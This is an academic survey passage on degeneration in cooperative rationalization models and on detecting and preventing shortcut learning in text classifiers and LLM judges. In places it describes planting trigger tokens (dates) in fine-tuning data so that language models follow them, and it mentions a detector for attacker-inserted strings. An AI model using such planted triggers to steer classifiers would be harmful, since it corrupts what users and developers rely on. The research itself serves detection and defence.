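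Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which a review is a bag of words, words occur independently, and the selector chooses each one independently. That model has no positions, so the proof does not cover a positional code. The same reasoning applies to one, though, because every review has a first token. The opposing selector can keep or drop that token just as the other selector does, so the discriminator gets no information from the first slot.

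The equilibrium depends on the opposing selector copying well. If it copies too slowly, a code can lower the loss for a while and may then become hard to remove, as in RNP. The attacker in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* is based on a similar idea and has the same weakness.

At test time, CAR selects words in support of both labels, so its rationales are useful for finding pros and cons but do not explain a particular prediction. During training, its selectors receive the true label as an input. Liu and colleagues give this as their reason for omitting CAR's accuracy from their comparison.

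With about 10% of the words kept, CAR raised F1 from 56.2% to 59.9% on appearance and from 47.5% to 50.9% on palate, but lowered it from 57.3% to 40.1% on aroma. Chang and colleagues suspect that the marked aroma passages often mix praise and complaints. CAR selects words for only one side, so it misses part of the passage even when the words it selects are right. These scores come from the best of several hyperparameter settings, and the main experiments include no planted code.

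### Comparing the rationale with the full text

Another group of repairs trains an additional predictor on the full text and uses its output to guide the original pair. *FR*, by Liu and colleagues, describes two loss terms in one such method, DMR (Huang et al., 2021). One term brings the two predictors' outputs closer together, and the other does the same for the statistics of the features computed from the rationale and from the full text.

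The output term does not prevent the selector from using a code. If the selector can predict the full-text predictor's output, it can encode that output in the first slot, and the two outputs will match. The feature term could be stricter, because a lone comma probably has different features from a whole review, but it may still allow one extra token next to a good phrase.

The method in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, A2R, uses soft attention instead. The selector outputs a weight for each sentence or token, and these weights have two uses. They determine the hard mask for the ordinary predictor, and they weight the text for an attention-based predictor. With $L_r$ for the ordinary predictor's loss and $L_a$ for the attention-based predictor's loss, training alternates between

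$$\min_{\theta_r}\ L_r + \lambda L_{JS} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\theta_s,\,\theta_a}\ L_a + \lambda L_{JS}$$

$L_{JS}$ is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictors' outputs $p$ and $q$:

$$JS(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac12 KL\big(p \,\|\, \tfrac{p+q}{2}\big) + \tfrac12 KL\big(q \,\|\, \tfrac{p+q}{2}\big)$$

$KL$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The design is meant to address interlocking. The predictor receives every sentence with some weight, so it always gets some training on the better one, and under certain assumptions its loss is convex in the weights.

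However, minimising the divergence can encourage a code. If the attention-based predictor gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive and the ordinary predictor gives 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10. If a code lets the ordinary predictor output 0.9 too, the divergence falls to zero.

The attention-based predictor may also do little to steer the selector towards the right words. In the experiments, it runs a bidirectional network over the entire review before applying the weights. Its state for a comma can therefore contain the sentiment of the whole text, so it could classify well with nearly all its weight on that comma.

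A2R nevertheless did better than RNP in its own paper. On ordinary beer reviews, F1 rose from 65.9% to 70.0% on aroma and from 51.0% to 58.0% on palate, but hardly changed on appearance. Another test added a clue to the text rather than to the mask: punctuation at the start of the review that matched the label 80% of the time. A2R reached 53.2% on aroma and 43.5% on palate in this test, where RNP had collapsed.

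### A fixed judge trained on whole reviews

DAR, the method of Liu and colleagues in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment*, trains its additional predictor first and then freezes it. The frozen predictor, $\mathrm{pred}_t$, learns from complete reviews:

$$\theta_t^* = \arg\min_{\theta_t} \mathbb{E}\, H\big(Y, \mathrm{pred}_t(X)\big)$$

The selector and the main predictor then minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[H\big(Y, \mathrm{pred}(Z)\big) + H\big(Y, \mathrm{pred}_t(Z)\big) + \Omega(M)\Big]$$

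Unlike the main predictor, the frozen predictor can't adapt to what the selector does. Every review it trained on had a word in the first slot, so it couldn't learn that an empty slot means "negative".

In the invented example, the frozen predictor has to guess when the selector sends only the code, but we assume it classifies the phrase as well as the main predictor does when the selector keeps it.

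| What the selector keeps | Main predictor's loss | Frozen predictor's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1.02 |
| Phrase alone | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Phrase and code | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Unlike RNP, DAR penalises dropping the phrase. But adding the code to the phrase still lowers the total loss, so a perfect optimiser would add it. The rationale would then look good and score well on F1, even though the main predictor might ignore most of it.

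The frozen predictor also has a weakness, because it was never trained on fragments. A selector that has already inferred the label can choose a fragment that pushes the predictor towards that label, whether or not a person would see the fragment as a reason for it.

Liu and colleagues offer a theorem that seems to rule out a code. It says that if all the losses reach their optimum, the main predictor gives the same output for the rationale and the full review. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the main predictor's output and $\hat{Y}^t$ the frozen predictor's. The proof first establishes

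$$P(\hat{Y}^t \mid X) = P(\hat{Y}^t \mid Z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\hat{Y} \mid Z) = P(Y \mid X)$$

From these it concludes that $P(\hat{Y} \mid Z) = P(\hat{Y} \mid X)$, but this step appears to swap one predictor for the other. The first equation concerns only the frozen predictor, and the second concerns the main predictor's output on the rationale. The losses don't involve the main predictor's output on the full review, because that predictor never receives a full review in training.

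It does follow that both predictors agree on the rationale, but a main predictor that reads only the first slot can meet this condition and still classify every full review as positive.

The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. After ordinary training, DAR's main predictor classified full reviews well on most of the beer and hotel aspects, which a predictor that relied only on the first slot could not have done. RNP's predictor broke down on two of the three hotel aspects.

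DAR also produced the largest improvement with BERT. On the appearance aspect, it reached an F1 of 72.8%, compared with 20.5% for RNP with BERT. This was still below the 79.8% that DAR reached with a GRU, and Liu and colleagues write that they don't know why pretrained models remain difficult.

### One encoder for both networks

Liu and colleagues invented the skewed-selector test for FR, a model whose selector and predictor share an encoder, the recurrent network that turns tokens into vectors. The encoder first processes the full review, and a linear layer turns each token's vector into a probability of keeping that token. The encoder then processes the masked review, and max-pooling and a second linear layer produce the label. FR adds no network to RNP, uses the same loss, and has about half as many parameters.

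The intuition is that an encoder that has to process whole reviews for the selector can't adapt entirely to peculiar fragments. Liu and colleagues also try to prove that FR's predictor gives the same output for all uninformative rationales. They call a token $t$ uninformative if

$$P(Y \mid X_s) = P(Y \mid X_s, t) \quad \text{for every subset } X_s \text{ of the review}$$

The proof starts with adding an uninformative token to a review. An optimal model should make the same prediction as before. According to the proof, the selector must therefore give the original tokens the same mask, and the encoder must then give them the same vectors. The proof's conclusion is that an uninformative token leaves the encoder's state unchanged, so a rationale made only of such tokens is encoded like an empty one.

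Both inferences fail. Different masks can lead to the same prediction, and the selector's linear layer turns hundreds of numbers into one, so different inputs can produce the same output. For example, a layer that adds two numbers returns 3 for both $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$. The second inference would require an injective layer, meaning one that never gives two different inputs the same output.

A small construction shows that the conclusion can fail too. Let the shared encoder compute two features at each token:

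- Feature A is high if the text from this token onwards is positive overall.
- Feature B is high if this token is a word and no slot comes before it.

The selector's linear layer can combine A and B to keep the first token only in positive reviews. The predictor's layer can ignore A and check whether B is high anywhere in the masked text. The first-token code can therefore work with a single encoder. If someone adds a neutral word to the front of a positive review, the selector keeps that word instead of the old first word. The prediction stays the same but the mask on the original tokens changes, which contradicts the first inference.

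Liu and colleagues also examined the vectors for two short test sentences, in which a comma and a full stop follow the word "good". The vectors for the punctuation marks were closer to the vector for "good" in the selector's encoder than in an RNP predictor's encoder. They count this as direct confirmation, but a steep output layer can separate two vectors that nearly coincide, and the plots show only the first 40 coordinates.

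Sharing the encoder does not prevent a code, but it seems to help training avoid bad selections. On the ordinary beer reviews, FR's F1 was 82.8% on appearance, 73.4% on aroma and 67.0% on palate. These scores are 10.5, 15.3 and 1.5 points higher than RNP's in the same paper.

An experiment with three-layer encoders gives better evidence that the sharing itself is responsible. On hotel cleanliness, a model with separate encoders was 97.0% accurate, but its F1 was 9.4%, almost exactly what a random selection would score. Nobody had planted a fault in this model. Here is what happened when the two networks shared more layers:

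| Shared layers | Aroma: F1 | Hotel cleanliness: F1 | Hotel cleanliness: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 9.4% | 97.0% |
| First | 65.4% | 7.6% | 96.0% |
| First and second | 74.2% | 21.8% | 97.0% |
| Third | 64.1% | 34.0% | 97.0% |
| Second and third | 71.7% | 34.5% | 97.5% |
| All | 74.9% | 38.3% | 97.0% |

Full sharing was best on both datasets, but the results for partial sharing are inconsistent about which layers matter. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 97.5% throughout, which makes it hard to accept Liu and colleagues' suggestion that developers using FR can take high accuracy as a sign that the model has not degenerated. FR's results after the planted code also cast doubt on this, since its accuracy was 81.5% when F1 was 63.4% but higher, at 84.8%, when F1 was only 51.0%.

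### More selectors, noise and other ways of training

MGR, by Liu and colleagues, trains one predictor with several selectors that start from different random weights. The loss is the average over the $n$ selectors:

$$\min \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\, H\big(Y, \mathrm{pred}(Z_i)\big)$$

Only the first selector is used after training. The selectors have different learning rates so that they differ early in training, but they are supposed to agree by the end.

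This can weaken a code that arises by accident. Suppose two of three selectors tend to keep the first token in positive reviews, the third tends to keep it in negative ones, and each signal is 75.5% reliable. Across all the rationales the predictor receives, the presence of the first token then matches a positive label only 58.5% of the time. Its information about the label falls from 0.20 bits to 0.02.

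The protection may not last. The predictor still gains slightly from following the majority, and its feedback then pushes the third selector to switch to the majority's code. Once all three use the same code, the average loss is as low as it would be with one selector.

Liu and colleagues support the method with the inequality

$$H(Z_i) \le H(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$$

which says that several selections together are at least as diverse as any one of them. This is always true, also for selectors that all use a code, so it doesn't show that degeneration becomes less likely.

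A second theorem deals with misleading words. If each selector starts out with probability $P_c$ on the right passage, and the predictor follows the majority, the probability of a wrong majority is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{(n-1)/2} \binom{n}{k} P_c^k (1 - P_c)^{n-k}$$

With $P_c = 0.6$, this falls from 40% for one selector to 27% for nine, but with $P_c = 0.4$ it rises from 60% to 73%. The theorem assumes that $P_c$ is above one half, and a selector with random weights may well fall short of that when it has to find one relevant sentence in a long review.

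Storek and colleagues add noise between the selector and the predictor during training, which makes a code less reliable. In a simplified version where each mask entry is flipped at random with a probability of 10%, a perfect first-token code would be right only 90% of the time. The selector could counter this by repeating the signal in three tokens. The majority would then be right 97.2% of the time, but the code would use two more tokens.

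Hu and Yu's guidance module did not reliably repair a deliberately broken selector. Ruggeri and Signorelli avoid interlocking by replacing joint gradient training with a genetic search, which tries many candidate selectors and keeps and varies the better ones. This search can escape a bad local solution, but it would not by itself remove a code that has as low a loss as the best phrase, because the two would score equally.

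### The repaired models after a planted fault

The two skewed tests give the most direct evidence. The table gives rationale F1 on the palate aspect. The columns for the planted code show the threshold at which the selector's pretraining stopped, and the last three columns show how long the predictor had trained on first sentences alone.

| Model | Nothing planted | Code, 60% | Code, 65% | Code, 70% | Code, 75% | Predictor, 10 epochs | Predictor, 15 epochs | Predictor, 20 epochs |
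|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2R | 58.0% | – | – | – | – | 45.5% | 27.7% | 0.6% |
| FR | 67.0% | 59.6% | 63.4% | 58.1% | 51.0% | 57.7% | 54.5% | 52.9% |
| DAR | 66.6% | 55.7% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 59.8% |

RNP collapsed at the two highest thresholds, but FR and DAR did not. DR, which only slows down the predictor, scored higher than both after the strongest code, at 59.7%. A2R has no results for the planted code, and it fails completely to recover from a bad predictor after 20 epochs.

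Neither FR nor DAR recovers fully from the strongest code, and each loses 16 or 17 points compared with ordinary training. DAR's accuracy also falls from 83.1% at the lowest threshold to 78.6% at the highest.

These scores show that the selectors found many of the palate words despite the bad start, but not that the predictors stopped reading the first slot. The analysis of DAR's loss suggests that training rewards the selector for including a code alongside a good phrase. Switching the first token on and off in the finished models would show whether the predictors still read it, but neither the FR paper nor the DAR paper reports this check.

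The planted fault also differs slightly between FR and RNP. RNP's predictor starts from random weights, but FR uses one encoder for both networks, so pretraining the selector also pretrains all of the predictor except its last layer. FR's predictor therefore starts with features that already distinguish good from bad palate descriptions, which may explain part of its advantage.

The comparison with A2R is also flawed because A2R's figures come from its own paper, where the selector kept one whole sentence, while FR and DAR selected individual tokens. Liu and colleagues consider selecting tokens harder, but it lets a model keep part of a passage, whereas a sentence selector gets it entirely right or entirely wrong.

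### How much depends on the baseline

Outside the planted tests, the size of the improvements depends heavily on which baseline result is used. Liu and colleagues tuned RNP for the *FR* paper and reported 65.5% on palate. For DAR, they took RNP's 51.0% from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. DAR's 66.6% is therefore 15.6 points better than the RNP result they took from that paper, but only 1.1 points better than the one they tuned themselves.

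The same thing happens to A2R. It beats RNP by seven points on palate in its own paper, but when Liu and colleagues changed it to select tokens in *FR*, it scored 57.4%, eight points below RNP.

Liu and colleagues took some care to be fair by choosing DAR's results by accuracy on the development set, a stricter rule than the one they used for the reimplemented baselines, whose results they chose by test F1. But this doesn't help with figures copied from other papers. They also used a single random seed throughout, and mention that DMR's best settings change a lot between seeds.

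DAR's main comparison leaves out FR, although the same group had published it a year earlier. Neither method is clearly better across the two papers' results. FR has the higher F1 on beer appearance, beer palate and hotel location, and DAR has the higher F1 on beer aroma, hotel service and hotel cleanliness. With BERT, DAR seems far ahead, since FR reached only 26.4% on appearance in a later paper by the group, though the settings may differ.

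All of these models still replace dropped tokens with zeros, so the predictor still receives the gaps that a positional code relies on. A simpler fix would be to delete the dropped tokens and renumber the rest. Another would be to add a random number of empty slots to the start of every training review, so that an empty first slot no longer means the selector dropped a word. Either change would remove the plain form of the first-token signal, but preventing codes based on length or vocabulary would still require a complement predictor or an opposing selector.

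## How are shortcuts, positional ones included, detected in other text classifiers?

An ordinary text classifier reads the whole input, so no selector can send it a code. If it takes a shortcut, the cue comes from the training texts or from the classifier's own architecture. Geirhos and colleagues show how position can become a cue with a toy example, a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned location instead of shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the arrangement changed. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. Rules based on shape, location or pixel count all do well on test data that resembles the training data, so a tester has to change the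 test data to find out which rule the network uses.

### Withholding part of the input

One way to detect a shortcut is to withhold part of the input that the task requires. In natural language inference, a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the label should depend on both sentences. If so, a classifier that never receives the premise should do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

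In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses from two large collections, SNLI and MultiNLI. The classifier uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. MultiNLI has one test set from the same kinds of text as its training data and one from other kinds.

| Accuracy | SNLI | MultiNLI, same kinds of text | MultiNLI, other kinds |
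|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Hypothesis only | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |

The cues come from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. The SNLI guidelines gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors" and a neutral sentence that added "to catch a stick". Many workers seem to have used the same methods, choosing a more general word for entailment, adding a purpose for neutral and using a negation for contradiction. Length also helps predict the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral.

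This test finds cues in a dataset but doesn't show that a classifier given both sentences uses them, just as predicting labels from masks alone doesn't show that a predictor reads the mask. A low score doesn't rule out cues either, because a cue may lie in the relation between the two sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis cannot detect this overlap.

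### Examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This overlap rule fails for the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". But in MultiNLI, it gives the right answer for 2,158 training pairs and the wrong one for 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a classifier could keep the overlap rule and learn a separate one for negation.

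Their challenge set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In half of them the rule gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. HANS also covers two narrower rules, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it. BERT, at that time a leading model, labelled 84% of the ordinary MultiNLI test examples correctly and scored as follows on HANS:

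| What the hypothesis takes from the premise | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken stretch | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

The two columns in McCoy and colleagues' results show that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. The average over all six cells, about 55%, would look like guessing on its own. Three older models did even worse overall, scoring 1% to 11% in the cases where a rule fails.

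The result fits the overlap rule but doesn't prove that BERT followed exactly this rule. BERT recognised 39% of the exceptions built with "and", such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor", but none of those that only swapped subject and object. A single rule applied to every example would have failed equally on both. A challenge set also tests only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and HANS is weak evidence about current models, which are far larger and have trained on far more text.

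### Changing the label or only the cue

A tester can also take one example and make the smallest edit that changes the correct answer. The HANS templates include such edits. For example, the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The managers helped the senators", but it does not entail "The senators helped the managers", which only swaps the two nouns. On passives, BERT's accuracy was 100% when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 0% when it did not (both rounded), so the swap hardly ever changed its answer.

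Other edits change only the suspected cue, and the answer should then stay the same. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted a cue so they would know what to look for. They fine-tuned language models with LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. In one experiment, they inserted a date at a random place in every training text of one class. They then inserted a date into all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class, and counted the predictions.

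| Training data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

Inserting one item led the classifier to give about 98% of the texts the planted label. This is an extreme case, because the date perfectly predicted the label in training, and accidental cues are usually weaker.

Edits that change only the cue work best when combined with edits that should change the label. A classifier that gives every text the same label passes any test of the first kind, and one that changes its label after every small edit may pass a test of the second.

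### Accuracy by subgroup

If a test set already contains texts in which the cue points to the wrong label, nobody has to write new ones. Suppose the cue agrees with the label in 95% of the texts. A classifier that follows only the cue reaches 95% accuracy, but it gets every text in the remaining 5% wrong. Separate accuracies for the two groups reveal this at once. (Some training methods use the same groups to discourage the shortcut.)

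Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to form the groups. They called a test example "easy" if that classifier had labelled it correctly and "hard" if it had not. Then they tested three models that read both sentences:

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
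| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

(The MultiNLI figures are for the same kinds of text as in training.)

They conclude that the models rely heavily on the cues in the hypothesis, but "heavily" may be too strong. The hypothesis-only classifier got every hard example wrong by definition, so a model that merely copied it would score 0% on those examples. The three models scored between 56% and 73%, so they also got a good deal from the premise. Hard examples may also be harder for ordinary reasons, such as unclear wording, in which case part of the gap has nothing to do with a shortcut.

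### Where attribution methods miss the cue

For most of the tests so far, a developer must already suspect a particular shortcut, or at least guess which part of the input should be insufficient for the prediction. Attribution methods are meant to work without either. They score each token by its influence on the prediction and highlight the highest-scoring tokens. If they highlight a date in a film review, a developer can see that something is wrong.

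It is less certain how often attribution methods find shortcuts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted word cues in training data and tested whether four popular attribution methods found them. The results depended on how each method was configured, and some configurations that earlier work had dismissed found the planted words better than the ones it had recommended. Developers usually don't know the shortcut in advance, so they can't tell which configuration to trust.

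Highlighting words also works poorly for some cues. If a classifier uses the length of the hypothesis, every token contributes a little and none stands out. If it uses the absence of a word, there is nothing to highlight. If it uses a word's position, the method may highlight the right word, but the reader will think the word's meaning mattered.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, looked for shortcuts inside the model, using actor names in film reviews as cues whose effect they could control. Certain attention heads focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution, traces these early decisions back to input tokens, and switching off those heads is a targeted way to repair the model. This is more specific than highlighting input words, but the cue was again a word rather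 than a position.

Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest a cheaper warning sign, the entropy of the attention weights $a_i$ over the tokens of a text:

$$H(a) = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

Attention entropy is low when a few tokens receive most of the attention. In one example, a review with planted dates had an entropy of about 6.90, and a review without them had about 7.60. A recommended check is to inspect a dataset if the entropy for one class is consistently less than 95% of the entropy for the other. All the planted cases examined fell below that threshold. But longer texts allow higher entropy, so two classes with different typical lengths could also fall below it without any shortcut. And if each class has its own cue, attention may be equally concentrated in both, and the comparison won't reveal either cue.

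### When every training answer is in the first sentence

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested position as a cue in question answering. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, where each answer is a stretch of the passage. A model answers by choosing where the stretch starts and ends, so the task is a classification of positions. Of the 87,599 training questions, 28,263 have their answer in the first sentence. They trained three models on only those 28,263 questions, then tested them on questions whose answers could be anywhere in the passage.

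The table gives F1 scores, which here measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The first row is a control that uses a random sample of the same size.

| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 70.5% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Answers only in the first sentence | 27.9% | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| The same, with passages cut after the first sentence | 63.2% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
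| The same, with the sentences shuffled | 65.2% | 81.9% | 86.2% |

The last two rows use the same questions and answers as the second row. Shuffling moves the answers to different places, so position no longer predicts them. Cutting the passages removes the later sentences that a model could learn to avoid. Either change restores most of the performance, so the choice of questions can't explain the low scores in the second row.

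Accuracy by subgroup shows what the average of 37.5% for BERT consists of. BERT scored 85.8% on questions with the answer in the first sentence and 12.1% on the rest. When BERT trained on the complete dataset, the two figures were 88.7% and 88.6%. It therefore had no noticeable preference for first sentences until the training data supplied one. (Correcting for the known answer positions during training brought the overall score back to 81.6%.)

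All three models are old, and their task makes this shortcut more likely than most tasks do. They output positions, so a preference for early positions directly gives them part of the answer. To use the same shortcut, a sentiment classifier would have to detect a position and then connect it with a label.

### Does the location of an inserted token matter?

Mateos Salles and colleagues varied where they planted tokens. They inserted dates, equal to 10% of the text, at the beginning, at the end or at random places in half the training texts of one class. The test reviews contained either dates in the same pattern or no dates. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a 335-million-parameter model was with the dates than without them. The LoRA rank determines how many parameters fine-tuning can adjust.

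| LoRA rank | Beginning | End | Random places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.64 | 11.54 | 11.66 |
| 16 | 4.62 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| 32 | 4.35 | 4.25 | 4.36 |
| 64 | 4.09 | 3.95 | 4.03 |

Location made almost no difference, and Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter. That is true for the question they tested, which was whether a model can pick up a revealing token wherever it appears. But the dates occurred in only one class, so the model could predict the label from their presence without registering their location. The test texts also followed the pattern of the training texts, so this experiment would not have shown whether a model had learned to respond to a date only at the beginning.

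One could test whether a classifier uses position by inserting the same date into every text, at the beginning for one class and at the end for the other. The date's presence would then not distinguish the classes, so only its position could help the model. A second test set with the positions swapped would show how much the model depends on them.

*CLASP* (2026) uses the opposite control, keeping position constant and varying content. Its classifier detects strings that attackers insert into a text to disrupt a language model's internal state. Each training file with a harmful string has a twin with a harmless string at the same character position. The number of inserts also matches, so the classifier cannot use position or number to identify the harmful file.

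A small gap also doesn't rule out strong reliance on a cue. With the same dose of dates in film reviews, the gap was only 0.81 to 0.95 points for one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, but about 12.3 points for a Mistral model with 24 billion. Mateos Salles and colleagues treat a small gap as robustness, but a model that already labels 96% of the clean reviews correctly can gain at most four points from any cue, even if it would follow a misleading cue closely. Putting the dates in the wrong class, as in the experiment with 25,000 texts, avoids this ceiling.

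### Language models as judges

Developers now often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. This is a classification with two labels, "first" and "second". To check for a positional shortcut, developers can swap the answers and run the model again. If the model relies only on content, its label should change, because the better answer has moved. If it outputs "second" both times, it has relied on position.

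*BayesJudge* (2026) reports such a swap test with three judges on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries. The table covers only pairs on which the judge's preference changed with the order of the summaries, and it leaves out ties.

| Judge | Problem cases | First place both times | Second place both times | Other inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
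| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

For Claude-Haiku-4.5, the preference goes almost entirely one way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer problem cases and a much weaker preference for second place.

GPT-4o-mini also preferred second place here, but it favoured first place when it compared answers to 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). The first answer won the majority of verdicts on 21 questions (72%). With GPT-4.1-mini it won on 17 (59%), which could easily be chance. The paper presents the difference between the models as evidence that the bias depends on the judge, but a gap of four questions is weak evidence by itself. The contrast between GPT-4o-mini's results on summaries and on answers is more striking, because it suggests that one model can favour different places in different tasks. *DIAL* (2026) likewise describes sensitivity to order as varying with the judge,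 the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

Difficulty matters because a close comparison leaves more room for a small bias. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, the effect is strongest when the two answers are of similar quality. A simple model shows why. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the judge's estimates of the quality of the answers in first and second place, and $b$ its preference for first place:

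$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma(q_1 - q_2 + b)$$

If the judge always picks the more probable answer, it picks the same position in both orders exactly when $|q_1 - q_2| < |b|$. With $b = 0.5$, a quality difference of 0.2 is too small to overcome the bias, but a difference of 2 is large enough. The same judge will therefore look more biased on a test set full of close pairs than on one with clear winners.

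*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that even when a judge grades one answer at a time, its scores depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores and on the order of the grading criteria.

These judges have a general preference for one position, whereas BERT learned a real regularity in the first-sentence training data, the position of the correct answer. A swap test detects both but can't distinguish them. For BERT, a comparison with training on answers in all positions showed that the shortcut came from the data. That comparison is hard to repeat with a commercial judge, whose training data may well have contained some link between order and quality. A fine-tuned judge is easier to examine because researchers can measure its preference before and after fine-tuning, and again after fine-tuning on the same pairs in reversed order. If the preference reverses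 with the data, training created the link.

### Why language models attend to the first token

Large language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of the input. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 405B. Most explanations in the literature attribute this to something other than a positional shortcut, though it may look like an extreme one.

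The first token is usually a marker for the start of the text. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to the head. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, whose contribution is so small that the head changes almost nothing. They argue that such idle heads keep the tokens' representations from blending together as they pass through many layers. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt, the effect spread much further through the model without the start marker.

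The first token is chosen because of the architecture. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that each token in these models can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Every later token can therefore use the first one, but the first token's state is the same whatever follows. This means that a start marker that opens every text can't carry information about the label. By contrast, the selector in a rationale model reads the text in both directions, so its state at the first token can contain a guess at the label.

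Findings from other architectures fit this account fairly well. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar concentration on the first token in Mamba, which also processes text in order but without ordinary attention. Diffusion language models don't generate text strictly from left to right, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a concentration in them that moves around and often falls on blanks or placeholder tokens.

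*BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work reporting that, in models that process images and text, the favoured token carries global information that affects the output. A start marker at the very beginning can't hold information about the later input in its own state. But the amount of attention it receives can vary with the input, and later layers might use that variation.

Heavy attention to the first token is thus poor evidence of a positional shortcut, since it also occurs in models trained on data with no link between position and label. It also complicates the entropy test, because a marker that receives most of the attention lowers the entropy for every text, with or without a planted cue. A tester can avoid both problems by moving the suspected cue and checking whether the predicted label changes.

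## How is shortcut learning prevented in general?

The method depends on how much the developer knows about the shortcut. A developer who knows the cue can change the training data or the loss so that the cue stops helping. One who only suspects a cue exists has to infer it from a model's mistakes or from differences between data sources.

The same example will serve for all the methods. A selector has processed 1,000 texts, half of them positive, and has then stopped training, so its masks no longer change. It made these choices:

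| | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| First token kept | 375 | 125 |
| First token dropped | 125 | 375 |

The cue "first token kept means positive" agrees with the label in 750 of the 1,000 texts. A classifier that follows it scores 75% overall but 0% in the two minority groups of 125 texts each. Its average accuracy across the four groups is 50%, which is chance level.

Suppose also that the words alone allow 70% accuracy in every group, and that their errors are unrelated to the cue's. Here are three possible classifiers, with losses in nats:

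| Classifier uses | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 75% | 0% | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| Words only | 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Both | 75% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.20 |

The third classifier assigns the same labels as the first, because it follows the cue whenever the cue and the words disagree, the cue being more reliable. It also has the lowest average loss, so ordinary training favours it. The methods below try to make training favour the words-only classifier instead.

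### Balancing and editing the data

If the developer knows the cue, the simplest remedy is to balance the groups. Subsampling keeps 125 texts from each group and discards the other 500. Reweighting keeps every text and counts each minority text three times. Either way, the cue agrees with the label half the time, and no classifier can reach a lower average loss than words-only.

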